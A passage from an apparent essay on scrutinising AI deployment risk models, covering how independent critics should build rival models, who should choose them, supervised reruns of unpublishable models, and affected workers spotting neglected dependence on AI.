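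The last row is especially useful because a reader who doubts both models can still ask how much damage dependence would do. The second row shows an assumption that both models share. That assumption may favor quick deployment if people would need an AI system to explain most of the 32 futures to them.

The strongest objection is that a critic can always find a model that reverses the verdict. Adding model C left neither deployment option with a guarantee, and Keyfitz warned that one can find a simulation for any degree of disaster. If every claim came with a reversal, readers would soon ignore the reversals. The critic's model should therefore fit the known facts about as well as the claimant's and use the same measure and options, and the critic should state which assumptions it changes.

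The critic's model need not be moderate. Knutti thinks climate scientists would probably learn more from an extreme model, and from its possible failure, than from another one close to the consensus. A claimant who could choose the critic would have an incentive to pick someone who disagrees only about details, so someone else, such as a regulator or a panel that includes members of the affected public, should choose.

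Some models can't be published in a useful form. Readers couldn't tell from a learned world model's weights what it assumes about dependence, and some details of a risk model could help an attacker. In those cases, the developer could let outside critics change the inputs and rerun the calculation under supervision, then publish the verdicts and the assumptions behind them. This would reveal less than full publication, because critics can change only the inputs they know about.

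Agreement between the claimant and the critic would still be limited evidence, since both might leave out the same variable. The people affected may notice the omission, and they can point it out without building a world model themselves. For example, a nurse may know that younger colleagues have never worked without a diagnostic system, and a grid operator may know that the last person who could restart the network by hand has retired.
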